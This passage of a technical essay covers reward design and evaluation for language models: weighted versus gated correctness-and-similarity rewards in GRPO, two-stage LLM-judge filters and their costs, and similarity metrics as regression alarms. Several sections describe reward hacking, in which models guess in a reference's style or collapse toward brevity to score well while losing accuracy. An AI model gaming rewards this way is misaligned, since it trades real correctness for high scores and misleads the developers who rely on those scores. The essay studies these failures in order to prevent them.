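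Rathmayr and colleagues took a weighted average of their classifier's score and that of LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark unsupported passages. The AUROC was 0.894 for the best classifier alone, 0.864 for LettuceDetect and 0.924 for the average. They chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

Averaging makes sense here because both scores estimate whether the source supports the response. Similarity to a reference measures something else, so averaging it with a correctness check lets good wording offset a false claim in the combined score.

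### Adding similarity or making it conditional

Suppose a training reward has two parts: a correctness check, which gives 1 or 0, and similarity to the reference "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927." A weighted sum might be

sum = 0.3 × correctness + 0.7 × similarity

A gate counts similarity only if the answer is correct:

gated reward = correctness × (0.3 + 0.7 × similarity)

With made-up similarities, three outputs receive these rewards:

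| Output | Correctness | Similarity | Sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1927, Canberra became the seat of Parliament. | 1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Parliament moved to Canberra in 1972. | 0 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0 |
| It was in 1927. | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With the sum, the wrong year scores higher than the short correct answer. If these three outputs form a GRPO group, their advantages are +1.40, −0.56 and −0.84, so training discourages the short correct answer more than the wrong one. *GDEPO* (2026) shows mathematically that a correct output can get a negative advantage when a reward has several parts. With the gate, the advantages become +1.04, −1.35 and +0.31.

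Giving correctness more than half the weight would prevent any wrong output from scoring above a correct one, as long as similarity stays between 0 and 1. But it might not be enough in training, because training also depends on how often each kind of answer succeeds. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the model can approach a hard question in two ways. Working it out gives the right answer 20% of the time, with an average similarity of 0.60. Guessing in the reference's style is right 5% of the time, with a similarity of 0.98. The average rewards are

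working it out: sum = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40; gated = 0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.16

guessing: sum = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.52; gated = 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.05

The sum favours guessing, while the gate favours working it out.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found this pattern when they rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its responses short. When they added the two rewards together, the model solved 22.0% of the problems in at least one of four attempts. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, it solved 58.1%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

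Brevity is probably easier to achieve than similarity to a reference the model can't see, so a similarity reward may do less damage than a brevity reward. Pappone and colleagues' reward for exam explanations added its components together, and their model's accuracy still improved. But the gate is a simple precaution. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a general version in which an easy reward counts only once a harder one reaches a threshold. They found that this worked better than giving the harder reward more weight. *StructReward* (2026) uses a similar gate so that partial matches with a reference solution can't make up for a wrong final answer.

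A gate still depends on its correctness check. If a judge passes a third of the wrong answers, those answers get full credit for similarity. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all get zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

### A two-stage filter

Outside training, a developer may save money by using similarity to choose which outputs to send to an LLM judge. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, 100 because they are off-topic and 400 because they contain on-topic errors. A similarity cut-off sends the judge all 100 off-topic outputs, 40 of the on-topic errors and 950 correct outputs. The judge catches 90% of the wrong outputs it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones.

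This estimate assumes that the judge costs $2.59 per 1,000 judgments, which Lukassen and colleagues measured for GPT-6.1 Sol, although their judgments compared two answers at a time. It also assumes that embeddings cost $0.01 per 1,000 outputs.

| Method | Outputs judged | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge everything | 10,000 | 450 | 475 | $25.90 |
| Judge only what similarity flags | 1,090 | 126 | 48 | $2.92 |

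The filter cuts the cost by 89% but also loses most of the errors. The other 360 on-topic errors never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge could catch only 140 of the 500. In general,

share of errors caught = share that the first stage flags × share of those that the second stage catches

Here that is 0.28 × 0.90, or about 25%. A better judge can't catch errors that the first stage didn't flag, but the developer can estimate how many there are by sending the judge a random sample of unflagged outputs. About 4% of those are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about eight errors.

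The opposite arrangement is safer. A low similarity cut-off rejects the clearly off-topic outputs, and the judge reads everything else. No on-topic error is accepted without the judge reading it, but the arrangement saves little money unless many outputs are off-topic.

A cheap model that reads the content would make a better first stage. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. They typically cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 judges. One of them, Jev, costs $0.04 per 1,000 outputs, so screening all 10,000 would cost $0.40. If it flagged 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs, the judge would read the 1,350 flagged outputs and catch 360 errors, at a total cost of $3.90.

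Those detection rates are assumptions, because Lukassen and colleagues tested which of two answers a model prefers. The developer could also send the judge any output the first model is unsure about. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional language, however, reversed even confident verdicts.

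### Whether to keep generic similarity metrics

Practitioners disagree about whether to report similarity metrics at all. In *Q* (2025), an entry in hamel.dev's FAQ about evaluation, Hamel Husain advises against using BERTScore, ROUGE and cosine similarity to judge the outputs of most AI applications. He recommends reading the application's errors first, then writing pass/fail tests for the kinds of error that occur. For example, if an assistant for estate agents offers viewings that aren't available, a few lines of code can check the calendar, and if it confuses two types of client, an LLM judge can look for that. A similarity score wouldn't detect either error. He makes exceptions for search and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is.

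The argument for keeping similarity metrics is that they can help a developer easily detect when an update has changed a system's behaviour. The developer runs the same 200 prompts before and after each update and compares the two sets of outputs. Running the old version twice shows how much the outputs vary without an update. If their average similarity is normally 0.93 and falls to 0.70 after an update, the model may be cutting its answers short or replying in the wrong language. Nobody has to write reference answers or predict the fault.

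This use avoids part of Husain's objection because the alarm measures change, not quality. But it would also go off after an update that made the answers better and shorter, and it probably wouldn't go off if the model began to write 1972 instead of 1927. A developer who already has good pass/fail tests may gain little from the alarm. A developer who has no such tests yet could reasonably use it as a cue to read the new outputs, but it is a poor basis for approving a release.
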